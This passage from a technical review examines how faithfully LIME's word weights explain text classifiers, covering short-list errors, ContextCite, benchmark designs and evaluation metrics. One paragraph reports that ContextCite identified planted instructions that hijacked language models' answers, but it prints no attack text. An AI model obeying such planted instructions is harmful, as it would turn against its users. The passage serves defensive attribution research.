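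The resulting list looks more balanced than the six strong words alone because it has evidence on both sides, but this is partly an accident. The three weak words are no more important than the 147 that LIME leaves out, and their weights are almost ten times too large. At K = 10, the list has four weak words, and their weights are larger than those of the strong words. LIME sorts the list by absolute weight, so these four words come first even though they have almost no individual effect.

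According to the project's README, users should predict the effect of deleting listed words by subtracting their weights from the prediction. For a weak word in this complaint, that would overstate the effect roughly tenfold. The low R² is at least a warning that the explanation fits the classifier poorly. This classifier has no interactions between words, so the poor fit is entirely due to the short list.

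### Near-ties and redundant words

At K = 10, LIME has four places left after the six strong words, and 150 equally strong candidates can fill them in about 20 million ways. If small differences between samples determine which words are chosen, two runs will share an average of only 0.1 words across those four places. The six strong words will appear in both runs, so the instability affects only the part of the list that contains the evidence against the label.

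Classifiers rarely give 150 words exactly the same weight, but a short list can still mislead if the differences are small compared with the sampling error. Having many irrelevant words makes this worse, because some will get sizeable weights by chance. Among 200 irrelevant words, the largest error is typically about three standard errors. With a standard error of 0.004, a word needs a weight above about 0.012 to stand out reliably.

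Redundant words can drop out of the list for a different reason. Suppose any one of five words in a complaint is enough to raise the output by 0.4, and ten other words each add 0.03. LIME's samples usually keep at least one of the five, so deleting another rarely changes the output. By the same averaging as before, each of the five gets a weight of only about 0.02 at the default bandwidth, and the default list contains only the ten other words. Deleting all ten would lower the output by 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 drop from deleting the five unlisted words.

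The full list of weights would include the five words but understate their combined effect. The short list leaves out the largest single influence on the prediction.

### When a short list is enough

A well-known result about the Lasso gives conditions under which a short list can be both accurate and cheap. The Lasso chooses coefficients that minimise

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − β·zᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|.

Suppose only k of the d true coefficients are non-zero, the noise has standard deviation s, and λ is set in proportion to s√(log d / n). If the inputs are not too strongly correlated, the distance between the estimated and true coefficients is at most a constant times

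s √(k log d / n).

The number of samples needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with k log d, where k is the number of relevant words and d is the number of distinct words in the text. With six relevant words, k log d is about 32 for 200 distinct words and about 38 for 600, so tripling the number of distinct words requires only about a fifth more samples. These values must be multiplied by a constant to give the actual number of samples. Kang and colleagues' interaction method also needs a number of samples proportional to the logarithm of the text length, but at its usual setting the multiplier is 3,840.

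Small errors in the coefficients don't guarantee that the list contains the right words. For that, the smallest coefficient of a relevant word must be large compared with the noise, and the relevant words must not predict the presence of irrelevant ones too well. The usual test of the second condition is to regress the presence of an irrelevant word on the presence of the k relevant words and check that the absolute values of the coefficients add up to less than 1.

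| Condition | Does LIME for text meet it? |
|---|---|
| Samples are independent of each other | Yes |
| Few words matter | Depends on the classifier and the text |
| Relevant effects exceed the noise | Depends on their size and on n |
| Relevant words do not predict irrelevant ones too well | Yes, but the margin shrinks as k grows |
| Errors are random noise | Not for a deterministic classifier, whose errors come from interactions |

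LIME's sampling rule ensures that the fourth condition holds. At the default bandwidth, the correlation between the presence of any two words is about 0.20, so the sum of the coefficients in the test is about k/(k + 4), where k is the number of relevant words. This sum is 0.6 for six relevant words and 0.93 for 50. It never reaches 1, but the standard theorem requires more samples as it gets closer.

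This correlation is the same for every pair of words, even pairs that nearly always occur together in ordinary writing. LIME deletes "San" and "Francisco" separately, so it avoids the Lasso's familiar problem of picking one of two nearly identical inputs at random.

The "few words matter" condition fails for the urgent complaint, where 156 of the 200 words have an effect. For that text, k log d is over 800, four times the number of words, so assuming sparsity does not reduce the number of samples needed. Ordinary regression needs only slightly more than 200 samples to recover all the weights exactly.

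LIME doesn't use the Lasso by default. With 5,000 samples and a few hundred words, it can fit a weight for every word first, and it shortens the list mainly to help the reader. Sparsity saves substantial computation when each query requires a lot of it, as with a large language model.

### ContextCite and the case for sparsity

The best evidence for short lists comes from research on explaining language models' answers. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) examines which parts of a supplied text, such as a Wikipedia article, caused a model to generate a given statement. The paper calls these parts sources, and in most of its experiments each source is a sentence.

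ContextCite works much like LIME. It makes copies of the text, keeping each sentence with probability one half. For each copy, it measures the probability that the model would generate the same statement and converts it to log-odds. A Lasso regression then gives each sentence a score. The regression weights all copies equally, so the surrogate describes the model's behaviour over all possible deletions, most of which remove about half the sentences.

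In one example, 32 copies are enough for a text with 98 sentences, two of which account for most of the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify using so few copies by citing the k log d result and measuring k, the number of relevant sentences. They deleted sentences one at a time and counted a sentence as relevant if its removal changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. Even long texts often had few relevant sentences.

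The ContextCite paper tested the method on question answering and news summaries, using 32, 64, 128 and 256 copies. The articles in one dataset, TyDi QA, averaged 166 sentences. One measure was how far the statement's probability fell when the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences were deleted. The other was the rank correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the model's probabilities under random deletions. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on attention, gradients, semantic similarity and single deletions on both measures, and more copies could improve it.

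They also planted instructions in the text to hijack the model's answer. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score. For 20 handwritten attacks on a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, it did so 90% of the time and always ranked the planted text in the top three. These are strong results, but such attacks are an ideal case for a short list because a single instruction takes over the answer.

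The tests are less informative about weak evidence spread over many sources. In the urgent complaint, deleting a strong word changes the probability from 0.35 to 0.27, a factor of 1.3. By the factor-of-two rule, none of the 200 words would count as relevant. Redundant sources can also fail the rule, because removing just one changes nothing.

Deleting each word by coin toss can also hide evidence that is spread across many weak words. About 75 of the complaint's 150 weak words survive in each copy, give or take six, so their total contribution stays close to −1.5. A surrogate that uses only the six strong words has an R² of 0.94 on these copies. For the full complaint, it predicts log-odds of +0.9, or a probability of 0.71, but the true probability is 0.35. Testing it on more random copies would not expose the error, because they also contain about half of the weak words. LIME varies the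 number of deletions, and under its sampling a surrogate that uses the same six words has an R² of only 0.14.

### Why sentences may be sparse where words are not

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried single words as sources, on 1,000 examples from DROP. ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods, but it predicted the effects of deleting words less accurately than the effects of deleting sentences. They suggest that a statement may depend on many individual words, or that words may depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

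Kang and colleagues found poor linear fits on DROP even though samples were plentiful, which supports the second reason, although their language model was smaller. The first reason may also apply, but not to every statement. In one of ContextCite's examples, about the points scored in the third quarter of an American football game, two words had scores of 14.1 and 7.1, and no other word had a score above 1.6.

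Treating a sentence as one unit removes the interactions between its words. If a passage states that a kicker scored "a 26-yard field goal", deleting either "26" or "field" may be enough to spoil the answer, and a linear surrogate has to divide the credit between them unless it scores the sentence as a whole. The answer to a factual question also tends to be in one or two sentences, but the sentiment of a long review can depend on the whole text, and Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms to explain it well.

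Masking whole sentences instead of single words doesn't solve every problem, since linear surrogates also fitted poorly when Kang and colleagues did this on HotpotQA. It can also make evidence that is spread across the text look concentrated in a few places. Suppose the urgent complaint has 20 sentences of ten words, and two of them each contain three strong words and seven weak ones. Those two sentences add 1.06 each to the log-odds, and the other 18 subtract about 0.15 each. By the factor-of-two rule, only those two sentences are relevant, and both favour the label that the classifier rejected.

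### Later work on sparse explanations

Work since 2024 has adopted ContextCite's design with little further testing of its main assumption. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same Lasso method to individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. It justifies using fewer samples than sources by citing ContextCite's evidence, which comes mainly from sentences. Because results for words on DROP were weaker, using so few samples for tokens needs separate evidence.

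*TracLLM* (2025) treats ContextCite as a version of LIME with equal sample weights and reports that it is suboptimal for tracing outputs to their sources in long contexts. *AttriBoT* (2024) aims to approximate the effect of removing each source on its own, and found that its methods traded off accuracy and computation better than baselines including ContextCite. Using that effect as the target favours methods built around single deletions and gives redundant sources no credit. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) aims to approximate the same effect, with a guarantee that covers all sources at once if the model is stable.

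The most direct criticism of sparsity comes from *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces the actions of AI agents back through long conversations. It compared semantic search with ContextCite, using 64 runs of the model for each use of ContextCite. Semantic search found distant sources but often misjudged how they were connected. ContextCite was weaker at finding distant sources, which the paper tentatively attributes to its sparse surrogate. An early message may affect an action only through later messages, so a short list can include the later ones and omit the message that started the chain. *Tokengeist* recovered more of these chains by tracing each source back to its own sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a similar failure within a single answer. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the second sentence follows from the first, and ContextCite may find no source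 for it in the text.

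## How well does LIME recover explanations that are known in advance?

Nobody knows how much each word truly contributes to a large neural network's output, so researchers test attribution accuracy on models or texts where the true contributions are known. LIME's scores on these tests range from nearly perfect to below zero. Its results on text are mostly good, but those tests were easy. The bad scores come from tabular data, and a surprising share of them result from how the researchers defined the right answer.

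### Where a known answer comes from

The most direct source of known explanations is a transparent model. In a logistic regression that uses only the presence of words, each word's contribution to the log-odds is its coefficient, which anyone can read from the model.

Researchers can also plant a rule in the training data. They might add the word "zebra" to positive reviews only, train a network on all the reviews, and expect LIME to rank "zebra" as the most important word. Or they can build a network in which some words have no path to the output, so that any sizeable weight on those words is a mistake.

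Planting a rule has a weakness, because the network might ignore "zebra" if "excellent" and "superb" already separate the classes well enough. LIME would then be right to leave "zebra" out, but the test would count this as a failure. Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this the blame problem. A poor score may be due to the explanation or the model, and the test doesn't show which. Comparing LIME's list with words that human annotators marked has the same weakness.

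Researchers can partly check whether a network uses a planted word, such as "zebra", by inserting it into negative reviews and seeing whether the network's output rises. If it does, the network uses the word, and an explanation that omits it may be unfaithful.

Rahnama argues that only transparent models let us tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault when an explanation looks wrong. He applies the same objection to tests that remove features and watch the output, because the model may respond badly to an altered input. The objection is weaker there, because odd responses to altered inputs are still facts about the model. He is right about planted rules, but he concedes that an explainer that succeeds on a transparent model may still fail on the models for which people need it.

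Tests also differ in how strict they are. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, distinguish tests of whether an explanation finds the right features, ranks them correctly, and gets the exact amounts right. Most tests on text don't check the exact amounts. In the 101-word review, LIME would have scored perfectly on a test that checked only for the most important word, and it got that word's weight nearly right, but it inflated the weights of nine other words sevenfold.

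### Product reviews and models that use ten words

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the first such test in the paper that introduced LIME. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, restricting each model to at most ten words for any one review. LIME then produced a ten-word list from 15,000 perturbed documents. They measured recall, the percentage of the words the model used that appeared in LIME's list.

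| Reviews and model | Ten random words | Greedy deletion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, logistic regression | 17.4 | 64.3 | 92.1 |
| Books, decision tree | 20.6 | 37.0 | 97.0 |
| DVDs, logistic regression | 19.2 | 63.4 | 90.2 |
| DVDs, decision tree | 17.4 | 47.6 | 97.8 |

The greedy method removes one word at a time, choosing the word whose removal most lowers the predicted class's score. It does badly on decision trees because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. LIME does much better on this redundancy problem, described earlier, because it deletes many words at once.

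These are strong results, but the test suits LIME very well. The list has ten places and the model uses at most ten words, so a perfect score is always possible. Wrong entries also don't lower recall. If the model used four words, a list with those four and six irrelevant ones would score 100%. The signs and sizes of the weights don't affect the score.

The reviews were probably short, too. Ten words picked at random from a text with d distinct words recover 10/d of the relevant ones on average. A random score of 17% to 21% therefore implies about 50 to 60 distinct words in a typical review. (This kind of average leans towards the shorter reviews, so some were certainly longer.)

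Longer reviews might not have hurt recovery much, however. With 15,000 samples and residuals of 0.1, the earlier formula gives a standard error of about 0.0023 at any length, so a word that moves the output by 0.02 would still be distinguishable from noise. The experiment did not test a classifier that relies on 50 or 150 words.

### Planted words and words the model can't use

Later tests on text replaced the simple classifiers with neural networks. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu and colleagues, 2019) used a network whose first part selects words from a review and whose second part makes a prediction from those words only. An explainer is therefore wrong if it ranks an unselected word above the words that decided the prediction. According to *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021), a method called L2X did better than LIME and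 SHAP on the 2019 study's measures.

The test somewhat favored L2X because it measures how well a method selects words, which L2X is trained to do, while LIME estimates additive weights. The words selected by a two-part network are also an imperfect ground truth. The network's first part reads the whole review, so deleting an unselected word can change which other words it selects. LIME would be right to give such a word some weight, so a fair test has to exclude reviews where this happens.

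Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018) used hybrid documents, which mix sentences from documents of different classes, instead of special networks. If a classifier labels the mixture "electronics", the word with the highest score should come from an electronics document. The LIME-style method in their comparison was among the most effective, but it sampled runs of consecutive words instead of deleting scattered ones. The result is therefore encouraging for the general approach but doesn't measure how well standard LIME performs.

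Hybrid documents have a milder form of the blame problem. A sentence from a cryptography post can contain the word "circuit", and a classifier may take that as evidence for electronics. An explanation that lists "circuit" would then be correct, but the test would mark it wrong. Carmichael and Scheirer class this test as a measure of plausibility, not accuracy. They class the two-part network the same way, which seems wrong, because there the answer comes from the network's structure and not from human judgement.

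In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings and colleagues (2022) planted artificial words that revealed the class and checked whether explanation methods ranked those words first. They tested LIME and three families of gradient-based methods on LSTM and BERT classifiers. Some popular method configurations did poorly even on the simplest shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues recommend repeating the test for every new combination of model and task, so a good result for one text classifier is weak evidence about another.

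Guidotti (2021) generated artificial classification problems whose correct explanations are known, for text as well as other data. According to Rahnama, the version for numerical features finds the point on the model's decision boundary closest to the explained case and uses the slope of the generating formula there as the true explanation. If the formula is linear, every case gets the same true explanation. That would be a poor standard for text, because two reviews contain different words and need different explanations.

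For large language models, the clearest planted-answer result is still ContextCite's success in finding malicious instructions.

A classifier whose output is decided by a single planted word is close to the one-word detector described earlier, so LIME should pass such a test easily. If it fails, the likely causes are the sampling, the settings or an odd response of the network to text with words removed. None of these tests shows whether LIME can divide credit among a hundred words that each matter a little.

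### How the choice of score can create an effect of length

To compare a list of LIME's weights with the list of true contributions, researchers have to reduce the difference to one number. Long texts affect the usual measures very differently.

Spearman's rank correlation sorts the features by importance in both lists and compares the positions. If Dⱼ is the difference between the two positions of feature j, then without ties

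ρ = 1 − 6 Σⱼ Dⱼ² / (d(d² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 on average when one of them is random, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It gives every position equal weight, so swapping the words ranked 150th and 190th lowers the correlation far more than swapping the top two.

Suppose only ten words in a text matter. LIME puts them first, in the right order, but the contributions of the remaining words are so small that it ranks those at random. The expected correlation is then approximately

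ρ ≈ 1 − (1 − 10/d)³.

The table gives this formula's results for four text lengths, assuming that the ten words contribute about 0.1 each, the others contribute almost nothing, and every weight has a standard error of 0.004, as in the earlier calculation.

| Distinct words | Top ten correct | Rank correlation | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
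| 20 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.996 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.984 | 0.057 | 0.003 |
| 600 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.955 | 0.098 | 0.003 |

The explanation is equally good in every row, because a user would see the same ten words with the same precision. But as the text gets longer, rank correlation falls almost to zero, and Euclidean distance grows more than fivefold because it adds up one small error per word. A researcher who plotted either measure against text length would wrongly conclude that LIME becomes much less faithful on long texts.

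If the other words' true contributions are exactly zero, they tie, and the expected correlation becomes the square root of the value in the table. For 200 words, that is 0.38, which still looks like failure.

Rahnama and colleagues prefer rank correlation in both of their large studies and acknowledge the problem. In the 2021 paper, they argue that it did little harm in their experiments, because at least one method usually averaged above 0.4 on each dataset. That isn't very reassuring, because with 58 features, a method that ranked the top nine correctly and shuffled the other 49 would also average 0.40.

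Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists, is much less sensitive to negligible words. Rahnama suggests that it may suit text and images better, and that rank correlation may suit tables. But cosine similarity can give a misleading explanation a high score. In the urgent complaint from the previous section, 150 weak words together outweigh six strong ones. An explanation with the six correct weights and nothing else scores 0.97, although it points to the wrong label. LIME's actual ten-word list for that complaint would score about 0.72.

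The three papers by Rahnama and his colleagues illustrate the choice of measure with the same two made-up explanations of three features. All three say that the first explanation scores better on rank correlation, and the two from 2023 add that the second scores better on cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. In fact, the first scores better on all three measures. The 2023 papers themselves give cosine similarities of 0.99 for the first and 0.81 for the second, and recalculating the Euclidean distances also favours the first. The general warning is still sound, as the table above shows.

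The evaluation ranks features by absolute importance because explanations usually list them in that order. An explanation with every sign reversed would therefore get a perfect score.

### Tabular data: twenty datasets and a reference point that moves

In the 2021 study, Rahnama and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI) on 20 tabular datasets. LPI replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and records the average change in the output. The models were logistic regression and Gaussian naive Bayes, which treats each feature as normally distributed within each class.

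Neither model's probability is a sum of contributions, but the log-odds are. For logistic regression, the contribution of feature j is

λⱼ = wⱼxⱼ,

its coefficient times its value. For naive Bayes, it is the logarithm of the ratio between the feature's probability density in one class and in the other. LIME received the log-odds to explain, with 5,000 samples, so for logistic regression its linear surrogate faced an exactly linear function.

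| Model | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.552 | 0.401 | 0.629 |

LIME's mean rank correlations with the true contributions were mediocre for such easy targets, and they varied widely. With logistic regression, the mean was 0.811 on the breast cancer data and 0.048 on a dataset about donors. LIME did better than both rivals on the other two measures, cosine and Euclidean similarity.

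The dataset closest to text is Spambase, which describes emails mostly by how often particular words and characters occur. LIME scored 0.606 with logistic regression and −0.259 with naive Bayes. Another experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the naive Bayes score, which seems to count heavily against LIME. Rahnama and colleagues rescaled the features in two other ways before training and repeated the test.

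| Spambase scaling | Value that becomes zero | LIME, logistic | SHAP, logistic | LIME, naive Bayes | SHAP, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Average | 0.606 | 0.244 | −0.259 | 0.182 |
| Robust | Median | 0.142 | 0.967 | 0.794 | 0.194 |
| Min–max | Minimum | −0.141 | 0.883 | 0.795 | 0.193 |

The emails and the number of features stayed the same, and the classifiers' accuracy hardly changed. But LIME's score fell from 0.606 to −0.141 for one model and rose from −0.259 to 0.795 for the other.

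For logistic regression, the likely reason is that the choice of scaling changes the true contributions that LIME is meant to recover. Suppose a filter adds 0.5 to the log-odds of spam for each percentage point of an email's words that are "free". The average email has 1%, and one email has 1.2%. Under standard scaling, zero means the average, so the word's contribution in that email is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. Under min–max scaling, zero means that the word is absent, so the contribution is 0.6, even though the filter's prediction is the same.

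Tabular LIME doesn't reflect this shift. By default, the package sorts each numerical feature into quartiles and estimates the effect of falling in the same quartile as the explained case, which rescaling doesn't change. Its weights resemble a comparison with the rest of the data. Consistent with this, its average logistic regression score over all 20 datasets was highest when zero represented the average (0.497), lower for the median (0.315) and lowest for the minimum (0.150).

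This explanation fails for naive Bayes, because a ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the units. SHAP and LPI barely changed across the three scalings, so LIME's output must have changed. The number of features didn't cause that change, but numerical problems might have. Any given word is absent from most emails, so the fitted normal curves can be extremely narrow, and tiny differences between sampled values can then produce huge log-odds.

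Text LIME doesn't have this ambiguity because deleting a word sets its count to zero, which is the only reference point. Words missing from the text aren't in the list. In Spambase under standard scaling, by contrast, even words that an email lacks have a "true" contribution, because a frequency of zero differs from the average frequency.

### Forty datasets, and an awkward result about categories

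In *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (2023), Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues repeated the test on the 20 classification datasets and added 20 regression datasets. LIME's mean rank correlation was 0.885 for linear regression, 0.258 for logistic regression and 0.137 for naive Bayes. They considered an average of 0.7 good and set 0.5 as the minimum. LIME scored above 0.7 on every regression dataset but below 0.5 on most of the classification datasets.

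The averages are lower than in 2021 because the classifiers were different, not because LIME changed. Naive Bayes, for example, labelled 95% of the travel insurance cases correctly in the first study and 7% in the second.

The gap between linear and logistic regression is harder to understand. LIME explained the log-odds of the logistic model, which are exactly linear, like the output of the regression model. The paper's suggested reasons for LIME's difficulty, that it fits a straight line to probabilities or that classifiers have more complex boundaries, therefore don't apply.

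The paper's own tables suggest a better one. Six of the 20 classification datasets have only numerical features.

| Dataset | Features | LIME, logistic regression | LIME, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 3 | 0.695 | 0.786 |
| Banknote | 4 | 0.918 | 0.844 |
| Iris | 4 | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| Pima Indians | 8 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.882 | 0.753 |
| Spambase | 58 | 0.856 | −0.389 |

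For logistic regression, LIME averages 0.84 on these six datasets, close to its result for linear regression. On the 14 datasets that include categorical features, such as occupation or marital status, it averages 0.01. For naive Bayes, it averages 0.60 on the six and −0.06 on the 14.

This gap could arise because LIME and the researchers define a feature's contribution differently. The researchers turned each category into a set of zero-or-one features. A person who isn't a teacher has a zero for "teacher", so that feature's true contribution, its coefficient times its value, is zero. Tabular LIME instead reports the effect of not being a teacher, which can be large. One occupation column with a dozen categories then creates eleven features that LIME appears to get wrong. This explanation is a conjecture from the published averages, and confirming it would require rerunning the code. But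 it fits the paper's finding that, on the real data, every method became less accurate as categorical features became more common.

Across the six numerical datasets, LIME's scores for logistic regression show no sign of declining as the number of features rises from 3 to 58. Rank correlation did not fall sharply on Spambase as it did in the calculation above, presumably because many of Spambase's features make contributions large enough to rank.

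In the 2023 study, Rahnama and colleagues also tested the effect of having more features. They raised the number of numerical features in artificial data from 1 to 45, keeping 20% of them uninformative.

| Model | Artificial data, more numerical features | Real datasets, more numerical features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | LIME barely changes | LIME barely changes |
| Logistic regression | LIME gets worse | LIME gets better |
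| Naive Bayes | LIME gets worse | LIME gets worse |

For logistic regression, the real and artificial datasets show opposite trends. The real datasets differ in many ways besides their size, so their trend is weak evidence either way. The artificial datasets are more controlled, but the number of informative features grew along with the total, and the score was a rank correlation. The experiment can't separate the effect of adding irrelevant features from the effect of spreading the evidence over more features.

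The same paper describes work by Liu and colleagues (2021), who found that LIME, SHAP and another method, MAPLE, were inaccurate on artificial tables with many uninformative features. Such tables are closer to long texts, where most words are often uninformative. But the result may not carry over to text, because tabular LIME draws values from across the dataset, while text LIME only deletes words.

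More samples didn't reliably help either. Accuracy on the classification datasets generally improved up to 5,000 samples, but on the donor and loan data it dropped sharply at 7,000. Rahnama and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because larger samples widen the neighbourhood. But LIME's sampling rule doesn't change with the sample size, and going from 5,000 to 7,000 reduces sampling error by only about 15%, so the drop looks more like an accident of the particular runs than a property of LIME.

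LIME's scores can also vary within a dataset. For the Adult income data, scores for individual people ranged from one extreme of the scale to the other, so a dataset's average score is a poor guide to any one explanation.

### Models with known interactions

Linear models can't show what happens when features act together. Carmichael and Scheirer addressed this with 2,000 artificial models, each a sum of terms such as x₁, exp(x₄) or log(x₁x₄). They varied the number of features, the number of terms, the number of features per interaction and the degree of non-linearity. They also trained models with the same kind of additive structure on three tabular datasets and small images of handwritten digits, but used no text.

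An explanation with one number per feature can't be compared directly with a model that has a term for two features jointly, so they group terms that share features and compare the totals. In the earlier "not good" example, the model's terms for "good" alone and for the pair add up to −0.4. At the default bandwidth, LIME's weights are −0.51 for "not" and −0.11 for "good", a total of −0.62. The test would count the difference of 0.22 as the error.

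This favors LIME. With a very wide bandwidth, LIME's weights are −0.4 and 0, so the total is right and the error is zero, even though the explanation doesn't show that "good" matters. LIME's errors in this study are therefore unlikely to come from splitting the credit for an interaction.

On average, explanations became less accurate as the models gained features, interactions and features per interaction. LIME's explanations appeared to improve with more features because its average left out the many models it failed to explain, and the models with many features that it did explain were simpler.

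On the real data, LIME's average cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) ranged from 0.062 for a neural network trained on the Compas dataset to 0.949 for a generalized additive model (a sum of smooth curves) trained on credit data. On the digit images, it was 0.253. SHAP's distance never exceeded 0.049.

The gap between LIME and SHAP is partly due to how the study converts their outputs into contributions. Suppose a house-price model has the term 20 + 2 × (rooms − 6), houses have six rooms on average, and the house being explained has seven. The true contribution is 22. LIME can find the slope of 2 exactly, but the study multiplies it by the seven rooms and gets 14. SHAP gives the difference from the average, which is 2. The study then adds the true average contribution of 20, taken from the model, and gets 22. This correction is legitimate because SHAP's values are defined relative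 to an average, but it restores the constant part of each term for SHAP, while LIME's share of the constant stays in its intercept and counts as an error.

Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that an explainer that does badly on additive models shouldn't be trusted on black boxes, which have more interactions. Rahnama and colleagues draw the same lesson from linear models. This is reasonable for tabular LIME, which fails this sanity check. It doesn't carry over to text so easily, because text LIME exactly recovers a model that adds up word scores, given enough samples and no limit on how many words the explanation lists.

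Their finding about interactions does carry over, at least in direction, since Kang and colleagues found many interactions in neural text classifiers.

### The claim that LIME works well in high dimension

One large comparison seems to point the other way. In *A comparative study of additive local explanation methods based on feature influences*, Doumard, Aligon and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and other methods on 304 datasets with four kinds of classifier, and concluded that LIME's and SHAP's approximations are particularly efficient in high dimension. A related paper, *A quantitative approach for the comparison of additive local explanation methods*, applies six measures to the same number of datasets.

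"High dimension" here means at most 13 features. The number is limited because the reference answer is an exact Shapley value for every feature, and computing those values requires evaluating every combination of features. There are 8,192 combinations for 13 features and about 10⁶⁰ for 200.

Doumard and colleagues measured error as the mean absolute difference between a method's values and the exact Shapley values. The error was smaller for datasets with more features, but they suspect this is because each feature then has less influence, which leaves less room for error.

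A useless explainer that returns zero for every feature would show the same improvement. If the features of a dataset share a total influence of 0.5 equally, its mean error is 0.25 with two features and 0.04 with 13. LIME's error would have to fall faster than the influence of each feature to show that LIME gets better with more features.

LIME was also the furthest from the reference on datasets with fewer than six features, and according to the study's abstract, both LIME and SHAP lack precision in individual explanations. However, LIME used only 100 samples per explanation, a fiftieth of the default for text. The reference was also a Shapley value, which LIME doesn't try to estimate, so some of its measured error is a difference between two definitions of importance.

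"Efficient" is easier to defend as a description of LIME's computing time. LIME's running time grew in proportion to the number of features, while the exact method's grew exponentially. That matters for long texts, but it isn't evidence that the word weights are correct, so the results on the 304 datasets don't really contradict the studies with low scores.

### Has anybody isolated the effect of length?

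None of these experiments shows that the number of words, by itself, makes LIME's attributions worse. The text experiments didn't lengthen the text while keeping the classifier's evidence fixed. In the tabular comparisons, larger datasets also had different kinds of features, more informative features or more interactions, and several of the scores change with dimension even when explanation quality stays the same.

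A controlled experiment would start with a set of short reviews and a classifier whose word contributions are known. The researcher would lengthen each review with words that the classifier ignores, keep the relevant words unchanged, and measure the errors in the weights LIME gives them. By the earlier calculations, these errors should barely change from 20 to 600 distinct words at the default number of samples, provided that the residuals don't grow. Rank correlation over all words would fall even if these errors stayed the same, so it isn't a good measure here.

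In a second version, the researcher would keep the total evidence constant but divide it among more words. LIME should do much worse here, because each word's contribution would eventually fall below its standard error and a ten-word list would be nearly arbitrary.

Together, the two versions would separate the effect of length from that of the spread of evidence. At present, the spread of evidence, interactions between words and the limit on the number of words listed all seem more likely causes of LIME's errors than length.

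## Do LIME explanations help to predict what a text model will do?

Researchers can test how well LIME's explanations predict the behaviour of any classifier, because they only have to change a text and run the model again. Some tests do this automatically by deleting the words that LIME ranks highest. Others ask people to read LIME's explanations and then predict the model's output. LIME does well on the automatic tests, but experiments with people have not clearly shown that its explanations help them predict what a text model will do.

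### Deleting the listed words, or everything else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, define two deletion tests. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the text x, and let r be the listed words. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r),

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone).

A good list has high comprehensiveness, because deleting its words lowers the probability a lot. It also has low sufficiency, because its words alone keep the probability high.

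For the earlier review "great cast but a boring plot", the toy classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.65. If the list contains only "boring", deleting that word lowers the probability to 0.25, so comprehensiveness is 0.40. Keeping only that word raises the probability to 0.90, so sufficiency is −0.25. A negative sufficiency means the model is more confident with the listed words alone than with the whole text, here because "great" is gone.

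Both scores depend on the length of the list, so DeYoung and colleagues average over several lengths. They rank all the tokens (words or word fragments) in a text and take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn. If B is this set of cut-offs, rₖ is the list at cut-off k, and r₀ is the empty list, the averaged score is

(1/(|B| + 1)) Σₖ [f(x) − f(x without rₖ)], for k from 0 to |B|,

and they average sufficiency in the same way. The table compares LIME's ranking with random rankings.

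| Dataset | Average tokens | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, LIME | Sufficiency, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 16 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.389 | 0.487 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 28 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 303 | 0.213 | 0.029 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 327 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
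| Film reviews | 774 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 3,583 | 0.028 | 0.000 | −0.154 | 0.005 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trial reports) | 4,761 | 0.006 | −0.001 | −0.128 | −0.026 |

LIME beat random rankings on both tests for every dataset. It also beat attention scores and simple gradients on every dataset except Evidence Inference, where gradients did better.

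LIME's comprehensiveness score is close to zero on the two longest datasets, but length may not be the cause. BERT could not process such long texts, so DeYoung and colleagues used a weaker network, which performed poorly (F1 scores of 0.47 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect). Gradients and attention also scored below 0.05 on these datasets. Across the five datasets whose models share a BERT-based design, LIME's score falls only from 0.223 at 28 tokens to 0.187 at 774 tokens, although the tasks also differ.

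These scores are weak evidence about a ten-word list. For a film review of 774 tokens, the five cut-offs give lists of about 8, 39, 77, 155 and 387 tokens. The tests also use only how the words rank, so they can't detect weights of the wrong size. For example, a deletion test would not penalise the inflated minor weights in the 101-word review, because "excellent" still ranked first.

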